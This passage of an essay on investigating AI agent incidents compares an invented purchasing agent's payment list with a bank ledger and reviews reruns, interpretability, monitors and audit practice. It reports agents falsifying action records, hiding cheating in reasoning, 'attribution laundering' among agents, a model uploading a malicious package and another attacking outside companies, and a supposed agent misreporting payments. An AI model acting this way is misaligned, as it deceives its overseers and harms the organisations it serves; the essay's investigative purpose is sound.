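| €4,800 | Paid | Rejected | The agent listed a failed payment as made |
| €9,700 | Paid to account ending 3310 | No such payment | Unexplained |
| €720 | Not listed, but on the list for May | Paid early on 1 June | The agent's clock was two hours behind the bank's |
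| €2,400 | Listed once | Paid twice | The runtime sent the request again after a slow reply |
| €1,150 | Listed once | Paid twice | The runtime sent the request again after a slow reply |
| €600 | Not listed | Paid with an employee's login | The employee paid by hand |
| €9,700 | Not listed | Paid to account ending 6274 with the agent's login | Unexplained |

Six of the eight differences have ordinary causes. Pustozerova and colleagues mention inconsistent clocks as a general problem in reporting incidents that involve several systems. Ordinary causes can still be expensive, and here the company has paid €3,550 twice and still owes €4,800. The runtime's log should show whether the agent ever received the bank's rejection of the €4,800 payment. The false entry was a recording fault if the agent never received the rejection. Otherwise, the agent reported a payment that it had been told had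 failed.

The two payments of €9,700 show why the investigator has to compare the agent's list and the ledger in both directions. Someone who only looked for the agent's claims in the ledger would think the agent had invented a payment, while someone who only looked for the bank's entries on the list would think it had made a secret one. Together, the two entries look like a single payment that went to the wrong account. An investigator who matched payments by amount alone would have paired these entries and missed the most serious problem.

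Even together, they do not prove intent. The agent may have believed a forged letter about the supplier's new bank details or confused two accounts. A thief may have used its login. Or the agent may have sent the money elsewhere and listed the right account to hide this.

The investigator can call the supplier to ask whether it changed banks, using the number on an old contract because a forger may have changed the one in the agent's files. The model provider's log should show which account was in the model's payment request. If it was 3310, something changed the number before it reached the bank. If it was 6274 and the model then listed 3310, the model's report was false, but the investigator still does not know why.

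The 409 matches are limited too, because they show that money moved but not that the company owed it. If an agent paid forged invoices, its records would still match the ledger. To find out whether the company owed the money, the investigator would have to check deliveries and ask suppliers. The ledger also covers only one account, so the investigator should ask the bank about any others that the agent could use.

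### Uses of the system's own records

Self-produced records are often the best place to find leads, because investigators can search far more of them than they could ask outside parties about. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking exercises, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

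An investigator can also treat a record as a claim to be tested. The purchasing agent's list is poor evidence of what the agent paid, but the investigator should preserve it even after finding it wrong, because it is excellent evidence of what the agent reported.

Some records that an AI system produces itself deserve more weight, particularly when they conflict with an outside record or go against the system's interest. A conflict with an outside record is useful because it shows where the account went wrong. An AI system's interest is harder to judge than a person's, but investigators can examine what its task or training rewarded. If training rewarded finished work, an agent's report that it left work unfinished is better evidence than a report that it succeeded. Even so, a report of unfinished work is not conclusive, since models sometimes report mistakes they did not make.

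In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' written reasoning was better evidence than the records of their actions. METR found that agents that wanted to falsify their action records showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, and often discussed the tampering openly in it. METR was not sure why, but one possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. A developer that penalizes such reasoning may be destroying evidence it will need in a later investigation.

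### Actions that leave no outside trace

A bank cannot confirm that a model noticed something odd about an invoice or considered a payment and decided against it. On these points, investigators have the model's own statements and two kinds of test.

Investigators can test an account by rerunning the model with something changed. If a copy of the purchasing agent paid account 6274 in 46 of 50 reruns with the letter about new bank details, and in none of the reruns without it, the letter probably caused the mistake.

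Anthropic used reruns to investigate Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package while calling the internet a simulation. Hints that the internet was real had barely changed the model's actions. When investigators added a line explicitly saying that its target was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. The model could therefore follow the limit, but its own recent actions seemed to make it less likely to do so.

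Reruns also pointed to a cause outside the model. An internal research model had attacked other companies after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic reran the task and gave the model permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The lack of that option had probably contributed to the attack, and investigators would have had difficulty learning this from the logs.

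The other test uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that turns this activity into written descriptions to examine 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. This is only a weak reason to doubt the model's account, because the tool can invent things. Anthropic considered the results inconclusive.

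Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than reruns or interpretability, because researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and answers. That experience helps them notice mistakes, but it does not make the model's account independent. Reruns and interpretability, by contrast, do not depend on the model's honesty.

Reruns are less reliable when several agents are involved. Suppose three agents have all read the same forged invoice, and any of them would pay it if the others did not. If investigators rerun the incident without any one agent, the money still goes missing, so each agent looks harmless. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording the work of groups of agents, notes that an agent might arrange this on purpose, and calls it "attribution laundering". Investigators could guard against it by rerunning the incident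 with different combinations of agents removed.

### Objections to this much checking

Confirming everything can take too long. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credit, but still had to leave most of the reading to AI. The law may not allow that much time. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

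A company can meet such a deadline by reporting what it knows and marking what it has not confirmed. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came with a general notice that the company would update it if any details changed. Anthropic later withdrew its claim about what the models had believed. The notice would have been more useful if it had been attached to that claim.

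Investigators can compare a list with a bank ledger without assuming that anyone lied. Most incidents are probably ordinary faults, and treating every one as a possible fraud would waste time and might lead investigators to mistake clerical errors for plots. In the invented example, the bank's records cleared the agent of most of the suspicion.

Outside investigators may also use AI. The Record reports that Hugging Face used an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The company had to run an open-weight model on its own systems because the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked the work. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read agent transcripts. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the agent's viewpoint, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. One of METR's AI analysts also overlooked a large amount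 of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

This is a serious problem for the analysis but a smaller one for the underlying records, which investigators can still check by hand. They should also ask how the outside party reached its answer. If a bank's AI assistant confirms a payment by reading the purchasing agent's email about it, the confirmation is worthless.

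Too much distrust of an AI system's explanation can also make investigators throw away good evidence. In Anthropic's testing, the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. But the same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. The monitor flagged none of that model's tool calls or their results. Investigators should therefore examine the actions before reading the explanation.

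### How much to check

The right amount of checking depends on how much harm a mistake could do and on whether the system could have altered its records:

| | The system could not alter the records | The system could have altered the records |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse | Check a few reports against the runtime's log | Check a random sample against outside records |
| Mistakes are costly or permanent | Check every important action against outside records, and use the log for the rest | Follow all eight steps, with investigators from outside the company |

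The choice of column depends on what the system was able to do, whether or not anyone has caught it doing it. The altered entries METR found were all small and obvious, but METR acknowledged that better ones would have been harder to detect. An unexplained difference is also a good reason to move to stricter checks.

A random sample can show that errors are uncommon, but is a poor way to find a single bad payment. Suppose the investigator had checked 60 of the agent's 412 payments and all of them matched. If 5% of the payments had been wrong, the chance of all 60 matching would have been less than 5%, so there were probably fewer than about 20 errors. That may be good enough for office supplies. But the sample had only a 15% chance (60 / 412) of including the missing €9,700 payment, and no sample from the agent's list could have included the five payments that were not on it. When both records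 are electronic, comparing every payment is usually easier.

### Published guidance

The existing guides mostly cover different parts of an investigation. Ezell and colleagues concentrate on causes. They distinguish problems in the system, such as its training, from problems in its surroundings, such as a faulty tool or a malicious email. They also divide an agent's errors into four kinds. In the case of the €9,700 payment, the agent might have overlooked a warning, misunderstood a forged letter, decided to skip a check, or entered the wrong number. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks like a person, so investigators can use these categories without settling whether it meant to do harm.

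*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), based on a forensic analysis of an agent called OpenClaw, describes how to determine responsibility for an agent's actions. Investigators trace each important action back through the transcript and decide whether the user directly instructed it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, or the agent started it by itself. If the evidence does not settle this, they classify the action as indeterminate so that they don't have to guess.

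Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what incident reports are for. A report that helps engineers reproduce a fault may not meet a court's standards of evidence. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system meant to serve both purposes by packaging an agent's run so that outsiders can check it for tampering and replay it. Step 5 would be easier if an outside party used such a system, but the package could still contain false entries.

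METR has the most practical experience. The Decoder reports that it has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehavior, but its own investigation at OpenAI was narrower. The two organizations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI requested, and OpenAI chose the dates. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted otherwise. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

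Some steps have a longer record in auditing than in AI:

| Recommendation | Support from fraud cases | Use in the 2026 AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records early | The FBI found Madoff's deleted programs on backup tapes | OpenAI did so on 5 July, but copied the message board late |
| Find contact details independently | Peregrine's owner controlled the address for confirmations | Not reported |
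| Get records from an outside party | Philippine banks exposed Wirecard's forged documents | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings |
| Look for what the record leaves out | Parmalat hid billions of euros of debt | METR traced 100 messages, using only OpenAI's records |
| Ask the outside party before the subject | Citadelle changed its answer after EY asked Wirecard | Not reported |
| Review actions without the explanation | Madoff's explanations repeatedly satisfied examiners | Anthropic tested this on a monitor |
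| Rerun the subject under changed conditions | Impossible with people | Anthropic did this with several models |
| State what remains unverified | KPMG did so at Wirecard | METR listed the gaps in its data and methods |

The two steps that no one has reported using are also among the cheapest to carry out. A company could try them before any incident by planting a few false entries in a test agent's payment list and contact file and seeing whether its investigators find them.
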